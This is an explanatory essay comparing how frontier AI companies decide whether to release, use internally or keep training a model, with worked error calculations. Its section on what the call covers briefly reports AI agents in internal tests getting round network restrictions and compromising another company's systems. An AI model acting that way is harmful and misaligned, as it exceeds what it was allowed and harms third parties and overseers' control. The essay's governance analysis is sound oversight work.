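# Who decides whether a frontier AI model is released: majority, consent, unanimity and single-executive rules compared

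## The decision and the four rules

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its day. Each time a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind builds one, somebody has to decide whether it is safe enough to release. Somebody also has to decide earlier, usually with less publicity, whether to keep training it and whether to let the company's own staff use it. These decisions are called go/no-go calls, as in rocket launches.

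A decision rule turns the views of the people involved into a binding outcome. Four rules cover most of what a company might do: a majority vote; consent, under which a proposal goes ahead unless someone raises a reasoned objection that the group cannot resolve; unanimity; and a decision by one executive after taking advice. All four sometimes give the wrong answer, but they tend to err in different directions, which matters because a company cannot reverse every mistake.

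### What the call covers

The decision covers more than public release. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must decide whether to continue developing a model, put it on the market, or use it, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on models that could cause severe harm, also covers changes to a model that has already been released. Letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) may require a new review, because the earlier safety evidence may no longer apply.

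A frontier model can be dangerous before its release, while only its developer is using it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers increasingly use their most capable models to automate their own AI research, with little outside oversight. How companies decide to allow this is mostly unknown, although they are increasingly open about public releases (*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got round network restrictions between May and July 2026 and compromised parts of the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

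OpenAI has also paused training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that in August 2026 the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller runs went ahead. In late September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Within days it separately decided to hold back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

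Even careful readers can confuse decisions about a model's release, internal use and training. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed holds on the general release of new models, on full internal use of one model, and on the training of the next. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that the six-week delay applied to the release. The TechCrunch report that Slashdot reproduced in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) applied it instead to pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, which Anthropic had moved from November to January. These are quite different precautions, because delaying pre-training doesn't restrict access to any existing model.

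The reasons for stopping can differ as well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework, which requires the company to restrict deployment if it lacks adequate deployment safeguards, and to pause further development if it lacks adequate security. The second requirement makes sense because a thief can steal an unreleased model.

A release decision has many possible outcomes besides yes and no. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, only to selected technology partners so that they could strengthen their defences first. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* opens with this episode. OpenAI's internal reviewers can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or different launch conditions. In practice, people decide on a package that specifies the model,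 its users, the safeguards and the release date. Whoever puts that package together has some influence before anyone votes.

### Two ways to be wrong

A release is wrongful if the company should have held the model, and a hold is wrongful if the model was safe to release. The terms fit the other decisions fairly well, so letting a dangerous training run continue counts as a wrongful release and stopping a harmless one counts as a wrongful hold. A rule that only makes release harder reduces wrongful releases but increases wrongful holds. To reduce both, a rule has to improve the information or judgement that goes into the decision.

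A company that holds back a safe model can still release it a month later, but by then it has lost a month of revenue, its users have gone a month without the model's benefits, and a competitor may have moved ahead. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a laboratory pausing alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Wrongful holds are also hard to identify afterwards because nobody sees that the launch would have been harmless, so a company that counts only visible failures will probably underestimate them.

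Whether a company can undo a wrongful release depends on how it released the model. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can switch it off. Anthropic's Fable, for example, went offline after its launch in June 2026. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #173* that the outage was in its seventh day and that the Trump administration was insisting that Anthropic first fix a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can do little more to undo the release than take down its own download page. Anyone who has already downloaded the weights can run the model, train its safeguards away and pass on copies.

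Switching off a hosted model has limits too, because it can't undo what people have already done with it. OpenAI reserves its closest tracking for capabilities whose severe harms are immediate or can't feasibly be remedied. For those risks, withdrawing the model would often come too late, even when it is technically easy.

### The rules defined

When a group of *n* members votes on a proposal to release a model, the proposal passes under a majority rule if more than *n*/2 of them vote yes. A supermajority rule requires a larger fixed share, such as two-thirds. Both rules count every vote equally, so a vote against release that is based on a test result has the same weight as one based on no evidence.

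A unanimity rule requires all *n* votes, but its effect depends on whether members are voting to release the model or to stop it. Unanimity to release lets any single member block the model. Under unanimity to stop, the model ships unless all *n* members vote to hold it, so one member can ensure its release. A company could truthfully describe either rule as deciding unanimously. The rocket launch uses unanimity to release. The launch team asks every station in turn, and one "no-go" holds the rocket.

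Under a single-executive rule, one person, usually the chief executive, decides after hearing advice and chooses how much weight to give it.

Under the consent rule, a proposal passes if no reasoned objection remains unresolved, however little enthusiasm members have for it. The voting rules count support instead. Consent is central to sociocracy, a method of running organisations through small groups. Sociocracy For All, which promotes the method, phrases the question to members as "Do you object?" rather than "Do you agree?" Its *Integrating objections in sociocracy* defines an objection as a reason to think that the decision would damage the group's ability to achieve its aim, so preferring something else does not qualify. To illustrate a preference that is not an objection, Belshaw's *3 advantages of consent-based decision making* gives the example of a vegetarian who never cooks Brussels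 sprouts but will eat them at a friend's house.

So consent and unanimity to release differ in how they treat a lukewarm member, who blocks the release under unanimity but lets it through under consent. Belshaw quotes two writers on sociocracy, Ted Rau and Jerry Koch-Gonzalez, as saying that individuals have less power under consent than under unanimity, while a majority still has no power over a minority. How far that holds depends on who judges whether an objection is reasoned. If the objector decides, any determined member has a veto. If the chair or the other members can rule an objection out, they gain power over the objector, and consent starts to resemble one of the other rules.

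Groups use the word "consensus" for several different rules, which obscures the differences between them. *Consensual Decision making* (Polletta 2011) describes processes in which members may agree, "stand aside" without blocking, or object. Some groups let one veto stop a proposal, while others accept near-unanimity. Growing the Commons quotes a definition from the international standards body ISO that requires the absence of "sustained opposition" by "any important part of the concerned interests" and adds that consensus "need not imply unanimity". Under this definition, one engineer with a good argument might not count as an important part. Sociocratic consent is stricter. According to Sociocracy For All's *The Difference Between Whole-Group Consensus and Dynamic Governance/Sociocracy*, each member must either consent or object, and the group cannot ignore an objection.

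### Defaults, advice and reversal

The default determines whether the company releases the model or holds it if the group reaches no decision. For a public launch, the natural default is to hold, because someone has to act to release the model, although an announced launch date can reverse that in practice. If a training run is under way or staff already use a model, doing nothing means that the run or use continues.

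Companies can choose a different default. OpenAI's default is to pause when staff can't resolve an alarm in its research systems. When its monitoring software flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the default. An advisory body is not one, since it can recommend but cannot block, and its internal voting rule matters only as far as the decision-maker listens. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is advisory in this way, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who inside a company can halt a system, and they don't count recommending a stop, requesting a delay or publishing concerns as that power.

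Prior approval and the power to reverse a release also differ more than they appear to on paper. When a board must approve a release beforehand, delay favours caution because the model stays unreleased until the board agrees. When a board can only reverse a release, the model stays available while the board learns of the problem, meets and acts. That may be tolerable for a hosted model, but reversal has almost no effect once outsiders have copied published weights, so a board that wants a say over publishing weights needs it in advance.

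### One panel, four rules

Suppose a panel of five must decide whether to release a model on Monday. Three members want to release it. The fourth is not convinced the model is ready but is willing to let the release go ahead. The fifth objects because the filter that should block hacking requests failed in long conversations during testing, and nobody has fixed it.

| Decision rule | Default: hold | Default: ship |
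| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | Released (3 of 5) | Released (3 of 5) |
| Consent | Held (one unresolved objection) | Released (no decision, so it ships) |
| Unanimity | Held (two short of five) | Released (no unanimous vote to hold) |
| Single executive | The executive's choice | The executive's choice |

Under majority rule, three of the five votes are enough to release the model, whatever the default. The filter problem has no effect unless it changes somebody's vote. Under a two-thirds rule, the result would depend on how abstentions are counted. If the fourth member abstains and the rule counts all five members, support is 60 percent and the proposal fails. If the rule counts only the votes cast, support is 75 percent and it passes.

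When the default is to hold the model, consent and unanimity both hold it, but for different reasons. Suppose the engineers fix the filter and the fifth member is satisfied. Under consent, the model is then released, because the fourth member has doubts but does not object. Under unanimity, it is held until the fourth member votes yes.

With a default of shipping, all three group rules lead to release. The fifth member can block a decision, but without a decision the model ships. Under unanimity, everyone must therefore agree before the company can stop. This is the ordinary situation for a training run already under way, though it may look perverse for a product launch. A company that adopted consent or unanimity for its training decisions but overlooked the default would gain very little protection.

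The executive releases the model if they agree with the three members who favor release, and holds it if the fifth member convinces them. An executive who is indifferent, like the fourth member, still has to choose one or the other. The default matters only if the executive puts off the decision.

### The case for each rule

Supporters of the single-executive rule say it is fast and makes one person answerable for the result. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named owner for every consequential decision because a committee can leave no one clearly responsible, although they also admire the launch team's rule that one no is enough to stop a launch.

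The argument for majority voting is that individual errors partly cancel. If members judge independently and each is right more often than not, the group should do better than its typical member.

A consent rule requires the group to address information that only one member has. On the five-member panel, the three supporters would have to address the filter result before releasing the model, whereas under majority rule they could release it without doing so.

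Requiring a unanimous vote for release gives the most protection against a wrongful release. A dangerous model is released only if every member either misses the problem or votes yes despite seeing it.

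## What the companies' written rules say

None of the seven companies compared below has published a rule under which a committee votes on whether to release a model. OpenAI gives the decision to its chief executive, and Anthropic gives it to two officers jointly. The others mostly name senior executives, or councils whose voting rules they don't publish. The companies differ more in who can stop the decision-maker and who can rewrite the rule than in who decides.

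### OpenAI's chief executive decides

Appendix B of OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework describes the company's procedure. Staff report on what the model can do and, if it crosses a danger threshold, on the safeguards they plan. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews these reports and sends a recommendation with its reasons. The group's chair makes any final decisions the group needs, including settling its view when members disagree. The chief executive or a delegate then decides and accepts any remaining risk.

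OpenAI relies on a single decision-maker at both levels. Because the chair doesn't have to count votes, the group could recommend a release that most of its members opposed. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the recommendation. But Appendix B doesn't require anyone to pass a minority's view up to the chief executive.

Leadership may also decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI states that the group has no ability to "filibuster". This is useful in an emergency because the chief executive can withdraw a dangerous model without waiting for a meeting. But the clause also covers releases, so the group can't stop one by withholding its recommendation.

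Leadership also appoints the chair and members to one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them. A member who often advises against release can therefore keep their seat only if leadership, whose plans they have opposed, reappoints them.

The group does make some decisions itself. It approves the accounts of how a model might cause severe harm and decides whether unclear cases fall under the framework. It also assesses whether a model has reached "High" capability, which requires adequate safeguards before release, or "Critical" capability, which requires them during development. For "Critical" models, OpenAI's guideline is to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. These requirements constrain the chief executive less than they appear to, because the chief executive also has the final word on whether safeguards are adequate.

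OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Appendix B adds no second approver for this case, so the chief executive would decide it like any other.

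The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the chief executive's decisions and demand reports. The board itself can only reverse a decision or order a different course.

### The committee that can halt a release

The board's position strengthened in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions to the change. Under the resulting agreements, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board and can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

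That goes further than Appendix B, because the committee can act before the model is released and without asking the full board to reverse the chief executive. But a release doesn't need the committee's approval, and if the committee does nothing, the chief executive's decision to release stands. The committee's voting rule therefore matters a good deal. If halting a release takes a majority, one worried member cannot stop it, and neither can an evenly split committee.

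Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee at the time of the agreements. He sat on the Foundation's board but attended the company's board meetings only as an observer, so he was further removed from the executives than any member of the Safety Advisory Group is. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher known for his work on AI alignment, joined the committee in September 2026.

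OpenAI's documents don't quite agree on who makes the final decision. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, refers readers back to Appendix B for deployment decisions. The framework describes the Safety and Security Committee as a committee of the Foundation's board, to which OpenAI presents material changes to the framework "for oversight", but it does not mention the power to halt a release. It also gives the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the company's EU provider, oversight of systemic risk for EU purposes, but does not specify whether they can block a model.

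All the documents are consistent with the chief executive deciding first. A careful reader would probably conclude that the Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision, because a company can't rewrite an agreement with two attorneys general as easily as its own policy. But reaching that conclusion requires comparing several documents, which an employee with an urgent concern may not have time to do.

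The two frameworks also cover different levels of harm. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The Frontier Governance Framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A model could therefore pass under the Preparedness Framework but fail under the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, and it could use the rewrite to bring Appendix B into line with the agreements.

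### Anthropic's two officers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) assigns the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. This version took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest when it updated its policy page on December 2.

The procedure centres on a Risk Report, which covers the dangers of the company's models and its reasons for going ahead with them. In-house experts draft it, other staff look for weaknesses, and the two officers receive both the report and the criticism. Under the policy, the officers make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting deployment or development plans. They share the decision, the report and the internal feedback only afterwards with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust,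 an independent body that Anthropic created to keep the company to its public mission.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model that only its own staff use, it has 30 days to publish its analysis after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, so staff may be using the model well before outsiders can read about those risks. The next Risk Report must explain how the company made its internal deployment decisions between reports and whether they still look reasonable. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions", so the officer has a role even when no Risk Report is due.

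The board and the Trust, as well as the officers, must explicitly approve the Risk Report when the argument for going ahead depends largely on what other developers are doing. Suppose a model would help terrorists build a weapon, but two rival models already on the market would help them nearly as much. Anthropic could then argue that its release adds little risk.

An extra check is sensible here because every developer can make the same argument at the same time, and the argument gets stronger as rivals get more careless. OpenAI has a similar exception with stricter conditions on the safeguards, but leaves the decision to one person. Anthropic's version comes close to requiring unanimity for release, since two officers and two bodies must all agree.

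Its weak point is the phrase "major role". The policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for judgement calls on interpretation, so an officer who does not want to involve the board can conclude that the comparison with rivals was only a minor consideration. The board and Trust see the report afterwards and could object, but the model may already have been released.

The Trust's independence also has limits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. He concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the founders will largely run the company until enough of them leave. He also thought the Trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the Trust's approval protects better against a careless officer than against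 determined founders, who include the chief executive.

### If the two officers disagree

Version 3.4 gives the final decision to "the CEO and RSO" but has no tie-breaker if they disagree about whether to release a model.

Anthropic's rule most naturally reads as requiring both officers to approve. Either one could then delay a new release until they agreed, so the rule would require unanimity in a group of two. A training run already under way continues by default, so if stopping it also required both officers, either one could keep it going.

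The chief executive could instead treat the Responsible Scaling Officer as an adviser. The officer is an employee, and the policy does not cover who appoints them or on what grounds the company can remove them. A chief executive who could replace the officer at will would in effect make the decision alone, though replacing the officer would probably lead to some resignations.

Staff have another route to the board. Anyone can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive outside that officer's reporting line. Anthropic gives the board quarterly updates on these reports and must promptly notify it of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. But two officers who disagree in good faith about the evidence haven't breached the policy, so this route doesn't clearly apply to them. Anthropic could close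 this gap by adding a sentence to the policy that sends such disagreements to the board and delays the model's release in the meantime.

### The pause commitment that Anthropic removed

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy limited what any decision-maker could approve. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks below acceptable levels. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company had to wait, whatever its competitors did.

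Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), released that February, ended this. It separated what the company would do on its own from what it recommended for the whole industry, and said of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if one careful company stops while the others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

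The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which are those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions match theirs. The policy does not commit Anthropic to delay in a close race where some competitors are careless about safety.

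Critics objected to the loss of clear thresholds. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told *TIME* in February that without them danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm. The criticism broadened over the year. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that by November several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

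In version 3.1 of its policy, in April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected an outright halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. The six-week delay he announced in the same essay supports this claim, because the company delayed even though no clause of the policy clearly required it.

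Still, freedom to pause protects the public only if the people in charge use it. The old commitment to pause applied whether or not the chief executive was worried, at least until the board changed the policy. Removing it gave the two officers more discretion, so the lack of a rule for settling disagreements between them matters more now than it did in 2025.

### Who decides that a threshold has been reached

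Much of what remains in these policies depends on capability thresholds, and the company itself decides when it has crossed one. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the clearest example. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI is doing a substantial part of the research.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quoted the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on its current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. The company wrote in the report that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

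Zinner thinks both statements can be true, which seems right, but together they leave the policy's consequences unclear. The policy requires an outside review when a significantly redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, and the commitments to delay depend on the same term. Anthropic has announced that its research as a whole has crossed the threshold, without identifying a model that has. Two reasonable officers could disagree about what this obliges the company to do.

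The outside evaluator METR had already found the question close. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of the report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the 2 that the policy requires. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not yet crossed the threshold. When a result is this close to the threshold, whoever has the authority to interpret it has much of the power over the decision.

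### Who can change the rules

A company's rule restrains its decision-makers only if they can't easily rewrite it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new text and a record of how it differs from the old one by the day the new text takes effect.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the ordinary decision process. The chief executive can therefore approve changes to the framework that is supposed to guide the chief executive, though the board can reverse them. Under the more elaborate rules for the Frontier Governance Framework, several executives may propose updates, the legal department oversees the process, and OpenAI must publish material changes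 and its reasons for them within 30 days.

Anthropic's procedure is the stronger one as written, but it has not made the policy hard to change. The company issued five versions between February and July 2026. Some tightened outside scrutiny. For example, version 3.2, in April, let the Trust request external reviews of Risk Reports and gave it approval over the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Other versions loosened requirements, such as version 3.4, which reduced the guaranteed audience for fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic justified this change by the sensitivity of the material and the company's growth.

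Anthropic had earlier amended a rule after breaking it. When it reviewed its first year under the policy, in 2024, it found that it had finished one round of model evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It clarified the rule and extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed evaluations were worse. The breach was trivial and the reason was fair. But a company could respond to a serious breach in the same way, and a board that hears mainly from the officers proposing the change may find it hard to tell the two cases apart.

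According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic intends to produce a policy framework on the speed of AI development to complement policies on releasing dangerous models.

### Five other companies

The 2025 frameworks of five other large developers cover this subject more briefly. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allows general release of a model that has reached a critical capability level only if an appropriate governance body judges the safety case adequate. The February 2025 version gave examples of such bodies, including the company's AGI Safety Council, but no rule for how they decide.

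Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 left the decision to senior leaders, who could approve a model, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of the same month, the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, receive a recommendation and make the final decision. Under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, also from that month, senior leadership approves the safeguards and reviews the safety evaluation as part of a go/no-go decision. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 provides for "risk owners" in areas such as weapons and loss of control, but doesn't identify who decides on a release.

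| Company | Who makes the go/no-go call | Who can stop it | Closest rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or delegate, after advice | Safety and Security Committee can halt; board can reverse | Single executive |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, if the case rests largely on rivals' risks | Unanimity of two to release |
| Google DeepMind | An "appropriate" governance body | Not specified | Unclear; council approval |
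| Meta | Senior leaders | Not specified | Unclear; executive group |
| Microsoft | Responsible executive officers or delegates | Not specified | Executive decision |
| Amazon | Senior leadership | Not specified | Unclear; executive group |
| xAI | Not specified | Not specified | Unclear |

"Not specified" refers only to the text of the frameworks, and someone may still be able to intervene. Any board of directors can dismiss a chief executive, and the chief executive of Google could presumably overrule a council at its AI laboratory. But these powers are slow or drastic, and a company that relies on them hasn't settled in advance how to handle an ordinary disagreement about a model. A framework that gives the decision to "senior leadership" doesn't specify whether three vice-presidents can outvote a fourth or whether the most senior person decides. The second seems more likely in most companies.

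*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study from December 2025, found, among other gaps in governance, that the frameworks of twelve companies leave unclear who makes the final decision and who can veto it. The study scored the frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, covering how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern the process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent.

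These scores measure only documents, and a company might have a clear rule that it has never published, or an excellent framework that it ignores. The study also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Even so, its finding on vetoes fits the table above, in which only two of the seven companies specify who can stop a release. Leaving a rule unpublished also has a drawback, since employees can't appeal to a veto they don't know exists.

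### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union all regulate how frontier developers manage risk, but none prescribes any of the four decision rules.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must cover how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out these processes. Either a single-executive rule or a committee vote can satisfy the law, but the state can seek penalties from a company that doesn't follow the procedure in its own framework.

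New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also focuses on published safety protocols and reporting serious incidents to the state, and leaves companies to choose who decides whether to release a model.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to regulating who decides on a release. Companies that sign it must set criteria in advance for which risks they will accept, and may go ahead with a model only if it meets them. They must also assign responsibility for overseeing the risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and independently checking that it is adequate. This is why OpenAI gives the board of its Irish subsidiary an oversight role. But the Code doesn't require the overseers to approve each release, so a company can comply without giving them a veto.

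Amodei wants American legislation to require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, and limits on how fast AI improves itself. The evaluators would have access similar to employees', which would help them spot a bad decision but wouldn't by itself let them block one. His most consequential idea for decision rules may be a waiting period. Nolan reports that he suggests companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one, and that Anthropic will try a 14-day version on itself. By default, a company would hold off during that period even if its chief executive and everyone else there wanted to go ahead.

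## How often each rule gets it wrong: the mathematics of committee error

Whichever rule a company adopts, the people applying it will sometimes misjudge a model. We can calculate how often each rule turns their errors into a wrongful release or hold, given assumptions about how accurate they are and whether they tend to err together. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first result of this kind in 1785.

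### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet considered a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, where one option is correct. He assumed that every member has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that members err independently, so one member's mistake makes another's no more likely. Under these assumptions, a group with an odd number of members (to avoid ties) becomes more likely to be right as it grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each member is right 80 percent of the time, a majority vote among three members is right 89.6 percent of the time, among five 94.2 percent, and among eleven 98.8 percent.

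The theorem also implies that when members do worse than a coin toss, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. If each is right 40 percent of the time, a majority of five is right 32 percent of the time, so the company would do better to let one member decide.

If 10 percent of models are unsafe, a reviewer who approves every model is right 90 percent of the time but never catches an unsafe one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) therefore separates general competence, which averages over all cases, from competence given particular facts. A release panel needs members who do better than chance specifically on unsafe models. If each member recognises only 40 percent of them, a majority of five will release 68 percent of the unsafe models, compared with 60 percent for a single member.

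The theorem also assumes a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. Whether a model will help an amateur build a weapon is a question with such an answer. But two reviewers could agree that the risk is 1 percent and still disagree about whether that is acceptable. Voting doesn't average out that kind of disagreement, so analyzing a committee whose members have different aims requires a different theory.

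### Five members, each right 80 percent of the time

In this example, the five members of a panel vote independently and sincerely, and each correctly identifies 80 percent of safe models and 80 percent of unsafe ones. These figures are invented to make the rules easy to compare.

Each member votes to release an unsafe model with probability 0.2. The probability that exactly three of the five members do so is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8², or 5.12 percent, where 10 is the number of ways to choose the three mistaken members. The probability is 0.64 percent for four mistaken votes and 0.03 percent for five, so majority rule releases 5.8 percent of unsafe models. The same method gives the other entries below.

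| Votes needed to release | Unsafe models released | Safe models held |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person decides alone | 20% | 20% |
| Any one of five | 67% | 0.03% |
| Two of five | 26% | 0.7% |
| Three of five (majority) | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 26% |
| All five (unanimity to release) | 0.03% | 67% |

Majority rule makes both errors less often than a lone decider because it uses five judgements instead of one. Requiring more votes than a majority adds no information, so it reduces wrongful releases only by increasing wrongful holds, which rise steeply. Unanimity releases only about one unsafe model in 3,000, but it holds two-thirds of the safe ones, because five reviewers who each recognise a safe model 80 percent of the time will all recognise it only 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵).

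The second row also applies to a company that requires unanimity to *stop* a training run. Such a company would continue 67 percent of its unsafe runs.

The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's two-officer rule. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer are each right 80 percent of the time and both must approve a release, they release 4 percent of unsafe models and hold back 36 percent of safe ones. If both must agree to stop a run already under way, they wrongly continue 36 percent of unsafe runs and wrongly stop 4 percent of safe ones.

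A company can reach the same decisions as under a unanimity rule with fewer reviews by asking reviewers one at a time and stopping at the first no. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) calls this a hierarchy and treats the cost of evaluation as central to choosing a rule. With the panel above and 10 percent of models unsafe, this would take about 3.2 reviews per model on average instead of five. The saving matters more the longer each review takes, but the company never learns what the remaining reviewers would have found.

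### How many votes to require

The best threshold depends on how common unsafe models are and how much worse a wrongful release is than a wrongful hold. The calculation is easiest in odds.

If 10 percent of models are unsafe, the odds that a model is safe are 9 to 1 before anyone votes. Each member has an 80 percent chance of voting yes on a safe model and a 20 percent chance on an unsafe one, so each yes multiplies the odds by four and each no divides them by four. A 3–2 vote for release has one net yes, which raises the odds to 36 to 1.

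| Votes for and against release | Odds that the model is safe |
| --- | --- |
| 5–0 | 9,216 to 1 |
| 4–1 | 576 to 1 |
| 3–2 | 36 to 1 |
| 2–3 | 2.25 to 1 |
| 1–4 | about 1 to 7 |

Of every 37 models that pass by 3–2, an average of 36 are safe and one is unsafe. Releasing all 37 would result in one wrongful release, while holding them all would result in 36 wrongful holds. Releasing them is better if a wrongful release does less than 36 times as much harm as a wrongful hold.

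Repeating the same comparison for each vote count shows which rule is best. Majority is best when a wrongful release is between 2.25 and 36 times as bad as a wrongful hold, because three yes votes out of five are then enough to justify release but two aren't. Requiring four of five votes is best when a wrongful release is 36 to 576 times as bad, and unanimity is best from 576 to 9,216 times. Above 9,216, even five yes votes aren't enough, and the company should hold every model until it has better evidence.

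Counting errors directly gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 models, moving from majority to four of five avoids 5.12 wrongful releases and adds about 184 wrongful holds, or 36 holds for each release avoided. Moving from four of five to unanimity avoids a further 0.64 wrongful releases and adds another 369 wrongful holds, or 576 holds for each release avoided.

Sah and Stiglitz derived the general condition for business projects that a committee accepts or rejects. Let *q* be the probability that a member approves a good project divided by the probability that they approve a bad one, and let *r* be the corresponding ratio for rejections. Let β be the share of bad projects times the loss from accepting one, divided by the share of good projects times the profit from accepting one. For a committee of *n*, the best number of votes *k* then satisfies

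qᵏ⁻¹ rⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ ≤ β ≤ qᵏ rⁿ⁻ᵏ.

On the five-member panel, *q* is 4, *r* is ¼, and β is one-ninth of the cost ratio. Setting *k* to 3 gives the range from 2.25 to 36. *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) derives the optimal rule in a more general framework that includes several earlier results.

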